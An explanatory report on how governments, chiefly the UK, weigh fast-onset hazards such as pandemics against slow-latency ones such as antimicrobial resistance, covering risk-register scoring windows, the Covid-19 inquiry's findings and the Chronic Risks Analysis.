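# How institutions prioritize fast-onset and slow-latency catastrophic risks

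## What fast-onset and slow-latency risks are

Catastrophic risks are hazards that could kill or impoverish people on a scale that overwhelms ordinary public services. Fast-onset risks do most of their damage within hours or weeks. Slow-latency risks build for years, and by the time the harm is obvious, it is too late to prevent much of it. Governments, international bodies and private funders must address both with the same limited money and attention, and how they divide these resources depends a good deal on how they think about time.

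Infectious disease includes both a fast-onset risk, a new pandemic, and a slow-latency one, antimicrobial resistance. A new pandemic is an infection that spreads around the world before most people have any immunity to it. Antimicrobial resistance is the growing failure of drugs against bacteria and other microbes, and it arises by natural selection. A course of antibiotics kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the rest to multiply, so every use of the drug, needed or not, gives resistant strains a small advantage. Alina Engström traces the process in a chapter of *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021), the collection by Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics just in case add to resistance, as do farmers who give them to livestock to speed growth. Resistant strains then spread through travel, trade and contact in hospitals.

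*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that resistance killed 1.06 million people in 1990 and 1.14 million in 2021, and forecasts 1.91 million deaths in 2050. These figures count only the deaths that would not have happened if drugs had still worked on the same infections. Counting all the deaths that would not have happened without the resistant infections raises the 2021 estimate to 4.71 million.

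That rise is gradual, and the death rate per 100,000 people fell from 19.8 to 14.5 between 1990 and 2021. Naghavi and colleagues also used the wider count to separate the causes of the change from 1990 to 2019. Falling death rates from sepsis, the body's runaway reaction to infection, reduced annual deaths by about 3.1 million, while population growth and ageing added about 2.5 million. Growing resistance, measured as the share of deaths from these bacteria that involved a resistant strain, added about 675,000. The net increase was only 163,000. Vaccines and clean water had prevented so many deaths among young children that the total barely reflected how often the drugs were failing.

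### Four measures of timing

"Fast" and "slow" can refer to at least four different intervals. Onset speed is the time from a disaster's first visible harm to its full force. Latency is the time from the cause of a harm until the harm becomes visible. For example, a worker who breathes in asbestos fibres may feel well for thirty years before a tumour appears. Arrival time is how long from now until the hazard strikes, which people usually know only as a probability. Lead time is how long a protective measure takes to build before it works. The values below are rough orders of magnitude.

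| Hazard | Onset speed | Latency | Arrival time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Seconds to minutes | Decades to centuries, as strain builds in the rock | Unknown | Years to decades, to strengthen buildings |
| Pandemic | Weeks to months | Days to weeks, from first infection to a recognized cluster | Unknown; perhaps next year, perhaps decades away | Months to years, for vaccines and hospital capacity |
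| Antimicrobial resistance | Decades | Months to years, from a drug's use to its failure in patients | Already here | Years for better care; a decade or more for new drugs |
| Climate change | Decades to centuries | Decades, from emissions to much of their effect | Already here, with worse to come | Decades, to replace energy systems |
| Asbestos disease | Decades, across a population | Commonly 20 to 50 years | Already here | Short for a ban, which does nothing for people already exposed |

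How fast a risk unfolds is a poor guide to how soon it will arrive. The earthquake has the fastest onset in the table and one of the longest latencies. A pandemic spreads in weeks, but the next one may be decades off, while drug resistance worsens slowly and is already killing people. A minister could reasonably put the pandemic first because it unfolds faster, or drug resistance first because it arrives sooner.

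Lead time matters mainly in comparison with the other three. If a vaccine takes longer to develop than an outbreak takes to peak, the work has to start before the outbreak. A government can ban asbestos within a year or two, but people will keep dying for decades from fibres they inhaled before the ban, so even a fully effective ban will seem to have failed for a long time.

New antibiotics have a very long lead time. Engström notes that researchers discovered no new class of antibacterial drug between 1987 and 2011. Naghavi and colleagues modelled two scenarios. In one, a regular supply of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a group behind many hospital infections, halves those bacteria's share of the burden by 2036, averting 11.1 million deaths by 2050. In the other, countries with weak health systems improve their care of severe infections and their access to antibiotics by 2030,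 averting 92 million deaths. The second figure includes deaths from infections that ordinary drugs can still cure, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that improving care and access, which has a shorter lead time, deserves at least as much attention as the search for new drugs.

The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of UK emergency planning, defines acute risks as "discrete events requiring an emergency response" and chronic risks as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, national security or the way of life. Under these definitions, a pandemic is an acute risk and antimicrobial resistance is a chronic one. *The Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), classes earthquakes as sudden-onset disasters but epidemic disease as slow-onset,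 along with drought and sea-level rise. Both classifications are valid, because the Cabinet Office sorts hazards by the response they require and UNDRR sorts disasters by how gradually they emerge.

The two categories also interact. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which lists 26 long-term problems from climate change to the effects of AI, warns that chronic risks make acute risks more likely and more serious, and gives antimicrobial resistance and infectious disease outbreaks as an example. Patients weakened by a new virus often catch bacterial infections too and need antibiotics that still work, so spending on resistance also helps prepare for pandemics.

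### The creeping crisis

Crisis researchers long concentrated on sudden events. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) proposed the term "creeping crisis" for much of what that focus left out. They define it as a threat to a society's shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops gradually and can move from place to place. The definition also includes precursor events, uneven attention to the threat, and partial or insufficient action by the authorities. It deliberately covers both the threat and how people respond to it, which they see as developing over time, though not necessarily together.

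The idea extends an earlier typology by Paul 't Hart and Boin, who classified crises by how quickly they begin and end. The Cuban missile crisis began and ended quickly, while a creeping crisis does both slowly. Other crises begin suddenly but end slowly, or build slowly and then end quickly, a type 't Hart and Boin called cathartic. None of the four timing measures captures how quickly a crisis ends, but this affects cost, because an emergency fund can pay for a month of floods far more easily than for a problem with no end date.

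A creeping crisis has a long incubation. Boin and colleagues take the term "incubation" from Barry Turner, who in the 1970s described how small faults accumulate unnoticed inside organizations, and they add Charles Perrow's observation that failures spread from one tightly connected system to the next. A creeping crisis can stall, reverse or accelerate as it develops, and its slow growth can end abruptly, even after decades. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) makes this abrupt ending central to its own category, "slow-developing catastrophic risks". Its *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences* defines these as risks that non-experts can hardly discern at first but that may lead to a critical transition, a shift of the whole system into a different state.

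Precursor events are smaller incidents that occur during incubation. Antibiotic resistance has produced many. In the early 2000s, a resistant strain of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* caused sporadic outbreaks across New York City. By 2006 it was spreading through hospitals in Israel, where the health ministry had no system for detecting it. Pakistan recorded 8,188 typhoid cases between 2016 and 2018, 5,274 of them extensively drug-resistant, and travellers carried the resistant strain to Britain and the United States.

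In the conclusion to their 2021 book, Boin and colleagues argue that such episodes often reassure people instead of warning them. Each incident is manageable, so someone deals with it, and attention then moves on as if the matter were closed. They compare this with a near miss at an airport, where investigators deal with the inattentive controller but don't ask whether too many planes use the runway.

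Attention is also uneven because public agendas can hold only a limited number of problems, and a single event can draw more attention than years of data. By Boin and colleagues' account, the Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Unclear responsibility is another reason. Risk managers handle hazards that everyone agrees are risks, and crisis managers take over once an emergency is under way, but neither group is responsible for a creeping crisis. Politicians who take responsibility for one are also blamed for it.

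Financial dependence can also delay action on a slow risk. Gas extraction from the Groningen field in the northern Netherlands set off small earthquakes for decades. Although earthquakes are typical sudden hazards, these were symptoms of a slow one. In their chapter of the 2021 book, Alexander Verdoes and Boin explain the inaction partly by the state's dependence on the gas. Even a small reduction in the earthquake risk would have had serious consequences for the national budget, and households in four countries relied on the supply. They also accuse the gas company and the economics ministry of actively keeping the matter quiet. The government eventually decided to shut the field almost fifty years before it would have run dry.

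Boin and colleagues listed COVID-19 as a creeping crisis in April 2020, a surprising choice because hospitals in much of Europe were then in the middle of an emergency. They listed it because experts had predicted a new pandemic for years, the virus had spread from country to country in full view while governments further along its path carried on as normal, and no clear end was in sight.

Engström, Marte Luesink and Boin later studied the Dutch and Swedish cases in detail. China alerted the World Health Organization (WHO) to a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and France reported a case on 24 January. Meanwhile, Dutch and Swedish health experts assured the public that the danger was low and the protocols were ready. By the chapter's estimate, the two governments took more than six weeks to move to a crisis footing. The authors call this a "slow surprise".

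Yet anyone watching northern Italy would have called the same period fast, since reported cases there rose from one to 150 within three days. Whether COVID-19 was sudden depends on whether its onset is measured from the first full hospital ward or from the warnings of earlier years. Sorting risks into fast and slow forces a choice between these starting points. Officials who classify a pandemic as sudden will tend to plan for the response, although most measures with a long lead time have to begin in the years before an outbreak.

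The definition of a creeping crisis includes an inadequate response, so a slow threat that a government handled well would not count as one. The 2021 book also presents its cases as a proof of concept rather than a representative sample. For both reasons, the book cannot show how often slow threats are neglected or whether sudden ones are handled better, though it explains well how neglect comes about.

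### Registers, budgets and legislative agendas

A government can also neglect a hazard at different points in its decision-making. Officials decide which emergencies to plan for using a risk register, a list of hazards usually scored for likelihood and impact. The budget determines which programmes receive money, and for how long. The legislative agenda, the short list of problems lawmakers are willing to spend time on, determines which hazards get permanent agencies, legal duties or new powers. Different people control each of these on different calendars, and high priority in one does not guarantee priority in the others.

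Pandemics are easier to place in a risk register than antimicrobial resistance. According to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (Business Continuity Institute, 2026), the July 2026 edition of the UK register lists a pandemic among the country's most severe risks, although legislatures have tended to vote large sums only after an outbreak. When the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its first assessment of health threats in June 2026, it named respiratory infections with pandemic potential as the greatest risk and described resistance as a driver of how other risks will turn out. That description fits the biology, but it leaves resistance without a single event for which anyone can draw up an emergency plan.

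Sudden events can also draw attention away from slow ones. *Governing fast and slow* (2022), a research summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), describes how policymakers in an acute crisis become absorbed in immediate problems and lose sight of the longer term. It adds that once they have settled on a time horizon, that horizon becomes embedded in plans and resource allocation.

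Governments have recognized antimicrobial resistance more widely than they have funded work against it. In WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), 173 countries report having developed a plan, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% report both the necessary funding and full implementation. Only 36% have a national reference laboratory equipped to test the relevant bacteria and fungi, so many governments with plans have little means of telling whether resistance at home is getting worse.

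## Scoring sudden hazards in a national risk register

The UK publishes enough about its risk register for outsiders to follow a hazard from first proposal to final score. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document for planners and ministers. In evidence for the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), Roger Hargreaves, then head of the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, called the classified version the starting point for all the government's preparedness work.

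The 2026 edition contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. All are acute, because the government analyses chronic risks separately. The 2020 edition had 38 entries. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the Lords committee that even that shorter list was little guide to where resources should go.

### From hazard to score

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that, for the 2023 edition, government departments own and score the risks in their fields. An older method paper for the classified assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gives the criteria for including a hazard. It had to have a credible chance of happening within two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year. For attacks, officials could rely instead on evidence that someone had the intent and the means, and that the country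 was vulnerable. The hazard also had to be serious enough to challenge central government and different enough from the others to be worth a separate entry. Officials set aside a hazard for later review if they had too little evidence to score it, or if its impact resembled that of a more likely risk.

New entries often follow recent failures. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government's companion to the register, a new entry on "digital resilience failure" draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, and the entry on a national power outage includes lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Officials treat AI mainly as a factor that worsens other risks, for instance by speeding up cyber attacks. The register has no entry for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down AI systems.

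After a hazard is included, the department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Using the same rule for every hazard stops officials from comparing a mild flood with a devastating heatwave. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population develops symptoms, and health and care services face much heavier demand for several years.

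The department then places the scenario in one of five likelihood bands. For non-malicious risks, such as floods and diseases, it estimates the chance that the scenario will happen in the next five years. For malicious risks, such as cyber attacks and terrorism, it uses a two-year period because these threats can change much more quickly.

To score impact, the department estimates harm on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the Lords committee that the method then in use took an average of the seven scores, a figure he considered meaningless. A disaster that scored 5 for human welfare and 1 on the other six dimensions would average 1.6, less than a lesser event that scored 2 on all seven. In the current method, the most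 severe consequences drive the final score, which runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).

Panels of outside experts then challenge the department's work. The government expanded these panels after the pandemic. By July 2025 it had set up five expert groups, with three more to follow, according to an update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry (UK government, 2025).

Finally, officials plot likelihood against impact on a five-by-five matrix. Under the older method, a hazard that scored high on both was likely to get its own plan. Less serious hazards came under generic plans for consequences that many emergencies share, and officials used their judgement for hazards that were severe but less likely.

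The 2026 register gives a pandemic a 5 to 25% likelihood over five years and a catastrophic impact. The only other risk with the same ratings is the failure of water infrastructure and loss of drinking water. The pandemic likelihood agrees with an older official estimate. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance of starting in any given year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* quotes the briefing. A steady 3% a year comes to about 14% over five years, near the middle of the register's range.

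### Two windows on one axis

The same likelihood band implies different yearly chances for different hazards, because the axis combines two time windows. If a hazard has the same chance *p* of striking every year, its chance of striking at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Solving for *p* converts each band into a range of yearly chances. The pandemic's band is 5% to 25% over five years, so its yearly chance is between 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1.0%, and 1 − 0.75^(1/5), or about 5.6%. For an attack in the same band, which has a two-year window, the yearly chance is between about 2.5% and 13.4%.

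| Likelihood band | Chance within the window | Yearly chance, five-year window | Yearly chance, two-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |

A flood and a cyber attack with the same score can therefore differ more than twofold in their yearly chance. Conversely, if each has a 2% chance of happening in any year, the flood scores 9.6% over five years and goes into band 4, while the attack scores 4.0% over two years and goes into band 3. Anyone who compares scores without adjusting for the different periods will underrate the likelihood of attacks relative to natural hazards and accidents.

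Sir Patrick Vallance, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, warned the Lords committee that calculating the two kinds of likelihood differently could skew planning and funding. It makes sense to assess attacks over a short period, since a five-year forecast of an enemy's intentions would be largely guesswork. But plotting the result on the same axis as a five-year figure distorts the comparison, which converting both to a yearly chance would fix.

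The committee noted that for many risks, especially malicious ones with no useful statistics, estimates of likelihood can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Each of the three middle bands spans only a factor of five, so officials may not know which of two or three bands a hazard belongs in, but the matrix still shows it in one square.

### A window that hides rising risks

The conversion above works only for a hazard whose yearly chance stays the same. If every hazard were like that and had the same window, a longer window would raise all the scores without changing the ranking. But when some hazards are becoming more likely, the length of the window can change the ranking.

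Suppose a hazard has a 0.1% chance of striking this year, and that chance doubles every year. The probability of getting through five years without it is 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984, or about 0.969, so its five-year score is about 3%, which puts it in band 3. Over ten years it scores 72%. The five-year window covers only the years when the annual chance is still small, so officials who saw the five-year score would rank the hazard below a pandemic that is less likely to happen within the decade.

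Repeating the assessment every year helps, because planners can compare successive editions and see the score rise. If the hazard has not struck after one year, its score for the next five years is about 6%, enough for band 4, and after four quiet years it is 42%. The warning can still come too late. If protection takes eight years to build and work starts when the hazard reaches band 4, there is a 43% chance that the hazard will strike first. Starting a year earlier, when the score was still 3%, would cut that chance to 23%. Frequent updates are therefore a poor remedy for hazards that need a decade of construction or research, though they work well for those a government can counter quickly.

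In 2021 the official window was two years, even for natural hazards. The invented hazard would have scored 0.3% over that period, putting it a band lower still. Hargreaves defended the short window to the Lords committee, arguing that officials could say more about a risk over a shorter period and became less certain of its direction as the period lengthened. Vallance disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee sided with the critics, concluding that the two-year window led officials to underrate both unlikely and chronic risks, and that their assessments of fast-changing risks would go out of date.

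According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government kept two risk assessments until 2019, one covering domestic emergencies over five years and the other covering national security over twenty. It then merged them, and the combined assessment's method did not keep the twenty-year horizon.

The committee asked for a five-year window, with annual reassessment and more frequent checks on risks with a high "velocity", whose likelihood can change quickly. It also wanted a 15-year assessment for risks that are chronic, unlikely, unpredictable in timing or among the most significant. It proposed grouping risks by a scheme from the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. Latency is one of the scheme's nine indicators, whereas the register's two axes show neither latency nor lead time. Renn's "Cassandra" class contains risks such as climate change, where likelihood and damage are both high and fairly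 well known but the delay before the damage keeps public concern low.

In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers accepted many of the committee's recommendations, rejected two and promised changes to the assessment method. The 2023 register lengthened the window for non-malicious risks from two years to five, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the change. In a January 2023 debate, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), committee member Lord Clement-Jones complained that the government did not seem willing to commit to anything beyond five years.

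The government has since begun to update risks more often, which it calls dynamic assessment, and the January 2025 register was the first to reflect this. The 2026 guide still gives only the five-year and two-year windows for acute risks. The committee therefore got its five-year window and more frequent updates, but a sudden hazard growing slowly towards a peak ten years away can still score low.

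The longer window also makes old and new scores hard to compare. On the current bands, a hazard with a steady 1.5% yearly chance would move from band 3 to band 4, because its chance is 3% over two years and 7% over five.

### One scenario for every pandemic

A register can also get the timing right but describe the wrong event. From 2005 until just before COVID-19, UK risk assessments consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. The Covid-19 inquiry found in its Module 1 report, on the country's preparedness, that these assessments had included only two scenarios for human infectious disease.

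| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Nothing on the list resembled a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza. By January 2023, COVID-19 had killed about 211,000 people in the UK, roughly a thousand times the 2019 estimate for an emerging disease.

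The health department based the smaller scenario solely on the SARS epidemic of 2002 to 2003, which never became a pandemic. It did so even though the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens, which had described such an event as likely, cautioned in 2013 that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. Officials assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic, which fits the older method's rule against listing hazards with similar consequences. Influenza and COVID-19 had similar consequences for hospitals, but they called for different preparations.

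The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about countermeasures. The influenza scenario left them out, on the grounds that nobody could predict how well they would work against a particular virus. The emerging-disease scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Neither scenario gave planners a reason to build testing and tracing for a whole country, because one disease would sweep through the population and a small tracing effort would stop the other. Emma Reed, the health department official responsible for pandemic preparedness, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or "track and trace" with her.

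A careful reader could have spotted the problem before 2020. One of the two infectious disease scenarios had several thousand times as many deaths as the other, with no scenario in between, and only one of them allowed for countermeasures. Assessments from 2008 to 2019 also repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

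Katharine Hammond, who ran the emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, argued that no government can plan for everything. She said the system used good risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed, then adapted them quickly when something unexpected happened. She also said her staff lacked the capacity to write several scenarios for each pandemic risk. Her argument about workload has some merit for a list of dozens of hazards, but much less for the one that officials themselves ranked highest, where even one more scenario would have exposed the gap in testing and tracing.

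The criticism is not just hindsight, because there were warnings before the pandemic. Experts throughout the Western world had agreed that influenza was the greatest threat, and the inquiry accepts that it still is. But Dame Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the swine flu response had already recorded unease that people might treat a worst-case scenario as a prediction. In 2013 Sir Mark Walport, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the prime minister that departments made only patchy use of the assessment when deciding on prevention. In 2016 officials rehearsed a large outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in an exercise called Alice, which raised questions about quarantine and self-isolation that arose again in 2020.

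The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended assessing risks against a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst-case ones. The UK government replied in January 2025, pointing to greater outside challenge in its risk assessment. In July 2025 it promised a review of its method, starting later that year, to consider how to give variations and additional scenarios more prominence. The inquiry had also recommended an independent statutory body for preparedness. The government declined to create one and opted for panels of outside experts to examine plans for each of the gravest risks in turn.

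The pandemic entry now describes "disease X", WHO's name for an as yet unknown pathogen, which corrects the assumption that the next pandemic will be influenza. The 2026 guide also warns that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than the 50% in the scenario. Still, planners cannot work out from a single infection rate whether they will need masks, clean water or mosquito control. The July 2025 update set out a plan to write a response for respiratory diseases first and then adapt it to other routes of transmission. This order is sensible, but it leaves the other routes until last.

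UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), a five-year assessment that complements the register, goes further in separating scenarios. According to Pulse's *Novel flu and coronavirus infections remain greatest health security threats*, the HSRA scores an influenza pandemic and a novel coronavirus pandemic individually and gives each a catastrophic impact and a 5 to 25% likelihood. Splitting a risk this way helps planners, but a register that does so also needs a combined likelihood for the whole class, or the risk will look smaller than it is. If the two pandemics are independent, the chance of at least one is between about 10% and 44%, which extends into the top likelihood band.

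### Severe space weather and the limits of a high score

An accurate score is useful only if someone acts on it. Severe space weather is a good test of whether that happens, because it has been on the register since 2011 and has a high score. A bad storm, caused by eruptions on the Sun, could disrupt air travel for several weeks, cause local power cuts and interfere with the satellite signals that many industries use for navigation and timing. In 2025 the government put the chance of a severe event within five years at 5 to 25%.

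That likelihood is uncertain. In a January 2023 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023), Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the Lords committee, said officials once rated a storm like the Carrington Event of 1859 as a one-in-100-year risk, then changed this to one in 200 because more than a century had passed without another. He called this an odd approach to probability. The long gap does support the lower figure, but only by about two to one, because the chance of 150 years without such a storm is about 47% if the yearly chance is 0.5% and about 22% if it is 1%. The 2025 score implies a yearly chance of at least 1%, although its scenario may be less severe than the Carrington storm.

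The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, examined the UK's preparations in *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026). It found that the Met Office, the national weather service, has built a forecasting capability that is well respected abroad, and that the government has drawn on scientists to understand the risk better. It also found that departments have begun to collate and rehearse their response plans.

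But fifteen years after the hazard entered the register, it was still unclear who was responsible for what. The government had not decided what outcome it wanted or how much disruption it would accept. Central government officials did not fully know how different sectors would respond, or even whether each would use a specific plan or a generic one. Few exercises had tested the plans. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has now taken over responsibility for coordination, which the auditors saw as a chance to close the gaps.

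A single capable organization produced forecasts that others could use. The response, however, depends on many departments, local responders and companies, and listing the hazard on the register did not determine who should coordinate them or what they should achieve.

Pandemic influenza had an even higher priority, but preparations for it also fell short. In 2016 a national exercise called Cygnus showed that the UK's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. The Lords committee concluded that the government had not implemented the central lessons before COVID-19 arrived. Karen Reddin, a disaster management lecturer who took part in the exercise, blamed a lack of will while the EU referendum and Brexit competed for attention. In 2018 the government published a 48-page Biological Security Strategy with only one page on implementation.

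These cases show that a high score does not guarantee preparation. They leave open whether it helps, because neither the auditors nor the committee compared high-scoring hazards with similar low-scoring ones. Space weather forecasting might well have received less support if space weather had not been on the register.

One weakness of the matrix is that it shows how likely and how harmful a hazard is but not how prepared the country is, so a government can neglect a risk for years without the risk moving on the matrix. The Lords committee wanted a second matrix that plotted impact against vulnerability. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the classified assessment in 2021, advised the government to base its decisions mainly on impact and preparedness because officials often cannot estimate likelihood with confidence, and the inquiry agreed.

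By July 2025 the Cabinet Office had begun work with the Academy on a pilot to assess both impact and the country's ability to respond to a broader range of scenarios. The government would still need to consider likelihood when choosing between two equally harmful hazards for which the country was equally unprepared. But for space weather, such an assessment would have distinguished the improvement in forecasting from the unfinished work on roles, plans and exercises, giving ministers a specific gap to close.

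## Assessing slow risks on a longer horizon

The UK register has covered only acute risks since 2023, when officials completed a long review of the classified assessment and removed the chronic risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, they did this because emergency planners would find the register easier to use if it contained only events that might need an emergency response, and because chronic risks needed a separate process for identifying and managing them.

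Both reasons make sense. A county emergency planner can find shelter for people after a flood but can do very little about declining biodiversity. The Lords committee had also wanted chronic risks assessed over 15 years, far longer than the register's window. But the government removed these risks from the register about two years before it had a replacement. On 8 July 2025 the UK Government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, its first assessment designed for medium- and long-term risks.

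### Inside the Chronic Risks Analysis

The Cabinet Office wrote the analysis with the Government Office for Science, which brings scientific evidence into policy. They consulted departments and outside experts to choose 26 risks across seven themes, from security to the environment. The UK Government published entries for only 25, because it was still reviewing its work on end-to-end encryption.

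Officials prepared each entry in three steps. First, they reviewed the literature and asked academics and other departments to challenge their reading of it. They then looked ahead, using existing government scenarios if there were any. Otherwise, they ran futures workshops, in which participants describe several ways a problem could develop without trying to agree on a forecast. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

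The resulting entries are a few pages each, with no scores for likelihood or impact and no fixed assessment window. The best guide to the intended horizon is an exercise the document recommends to businesses and other organizations. Staff pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which they combine. In the document's example, AI makes ransomware more dangerous while a skills shortage keeps firms from hiring enough people to defend themselves. Staff then work out the consequences of the most challenging scenario after two to three, three to five and five to twenty years, and choose three measures to work on first.

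### The entry on antimicrobial resistance

The entry on antimicrobial resistance begins with drug use. People worldwide took 46% more antibiotics in 2018 than in 2000, and farmers gave livestock an estimated 58% more antimicrobials in 2020 than in 2010. In Britain, use in people has declined in recent years, and use in livestock has fallen by 59% since 2014. Even so, severe resistant infections in England rose by 6.6% between 2020 and 2022, to nearly 58,000, after a dip during the pandemic.

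According to the entry, the people most exposed are babies, older people and patients with weak immune systems, who could die of infections that used to be easy to treat. Hospitals would have fewer free beds because patients would stay longer, and farmers could lose crops to resistant fungi.

The entry's mitigations are a 20-year government "vision", a five-year national action plan launched in 2024, a promise to include resistance in a real-time "Biothreats Radar", and two funds that support work in poorer countries. It gives no target, budget or lead department for any of these. According to the document, the mitigations in its entries are examples and may not be current policy, so a reader cannot tell from the entry whether the response is large enough.

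The futures work has a similar problem. In one long-term scenario, the world curbs antimicrobial use as Britain has done, which slows the evolution of resistance. In another, microbes that resist many drugs come to dominate healthcare and make hip replacements and caesarean sections more dangerous. The entry doesn't indicate which is more likely, or what early signs would show that the second had begun. Its main figure for the future is a cumulative cost that "some estimates" put at $100 trillion by 2050.

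Better figures were available. The year before, Naghavi and colleagues had published forecasts of deaths to 2050, with and without better care or new drugs. Officials could have included these forecasts and still declined to score the risk.

### What the missing scores cost

The government argues against scoring chronic risks on the grounds that their "systemic and enduring nature" makes traditional probabilistic assessment less effective. It is right about likelihood scores, because a risk like antimicrobial resistance is already happening. Every edition would put it in the top likelihood band, and readers would learn nothing from the score.

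The argument is much weaker for impact. Officials could estimate how many people resistance will kill over the next five or twenty years, or the chance that yearly deaths will pass some threshold by 2040. These estimates would be uncertain, but so are many of the likelihoods already in the register.

New Zealand scores the risks from climate change, a slow risk, in a national assessment. The Climate Change Commission's *Guide to the NCCRA full assessment* (2026) explains how the assessment rates each risk for severity and for policy readiness, meaning how well current policies and plans cover the risk and how well the authorities can carry them out. A third score, new in 2026, measures how connected the risks are and whether one action could reduce several of them. The assessment covers future risks as well as current ones, according to the Commission's *Summary of method for the 2026 National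 Climate Change Risk Assessment* (2026).

The readiness score measures preparation, which the UK's matrix does not. But the New Zealand assessment covers only risks from climate change, so it shows that officials can score a slow hazard, but not how they should compare one with a pandemic.

The UK's register rates a pandemic among the country's gravest risks, but there is no comparable rating for antimicrobial resistance, so a minister with money for one more programme has no comparable ratings to help choose between them. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* does provide a ranking of sorts, based on the impact maps. "Challenges to international institutions" directly affects the largest number of other risks and vulnerabilities, because countries that cannot cooperate will struggle with climate change, terrorism and many other problems. State threats have the most connections overall, including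 direct effects on 11 acute risks.

These counts are useful for deciding how to tackle a risk. Competition for critical minerals, for instance, affects 14 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it. Progress on other risks will therefore do little to reduce this competition, so it needs measures of its own.

The counts are a much less reliable guide to importance. The maps show whether one risk worsens or lessens another but not by how much, so ten trivial effects count for more than one disastrous effect. The totals also depend on how officials divided up the list. Biosecurity has six entries and climate change has one, so a trend that worsens every kind of disease can score six connections, while one that worsens every effect of climate change scores one.

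Calling a risk chronic can also keep it out of the register. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the register's next edition would include AI loss of control. The minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

### Scoring a slow risk through sudden events

Another approach is to score the emergencies that a chronic risk could cause. UKHSA does this in its *Health Security Risk Assessment*. The assessment covers only acute events, but it includes some because antimicrobial resistance is likely to change them. In one scenario, gonorrhoea spreads across the UK and causes 100,000 cases, of which 5,000 are resistant to the main antibiotic. Treatment fails in 500 of the resistant cases. In another, the drug-resistant fungus *Candidozyma auris* causes outbreaks in ten hospitals at once. The longest lasts 18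 months, and tens of patients die.

Scenarios like these give clinics and hospitals something specific to prepare for, but they measure resistance as a whole poorly because most of the harm happens outside any recognized emergency. If England continues to have about 58,000 severe resistant infections a year, it will have about 290,000 over the assessment's five years. Most will be separate cases in separate hospitals that no single scenario includes.

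A longer window alone would not get antimicrobial resistance the priority it deserves. It already causes many deaths over five years, but the register leaves it out because those deaths are spread out over time.

The government has since tied its two assessments more closely together. In October 2025, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a question about climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. He said in *Climate Change* (Jarvis, 2025) that policymakers "are encouraged" to consider chronic risks whenever they update the register. The UK government's 2026 guide makes this a requirement for the departments that own acute risks, which "must also evidence" how chronic risks show up in acute events and make them worse.

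This is an improvement because a department that assesses a pandemic should now account for patients who would catch bacterial infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The pandemic entry should reflect any deaths that resistance adds.

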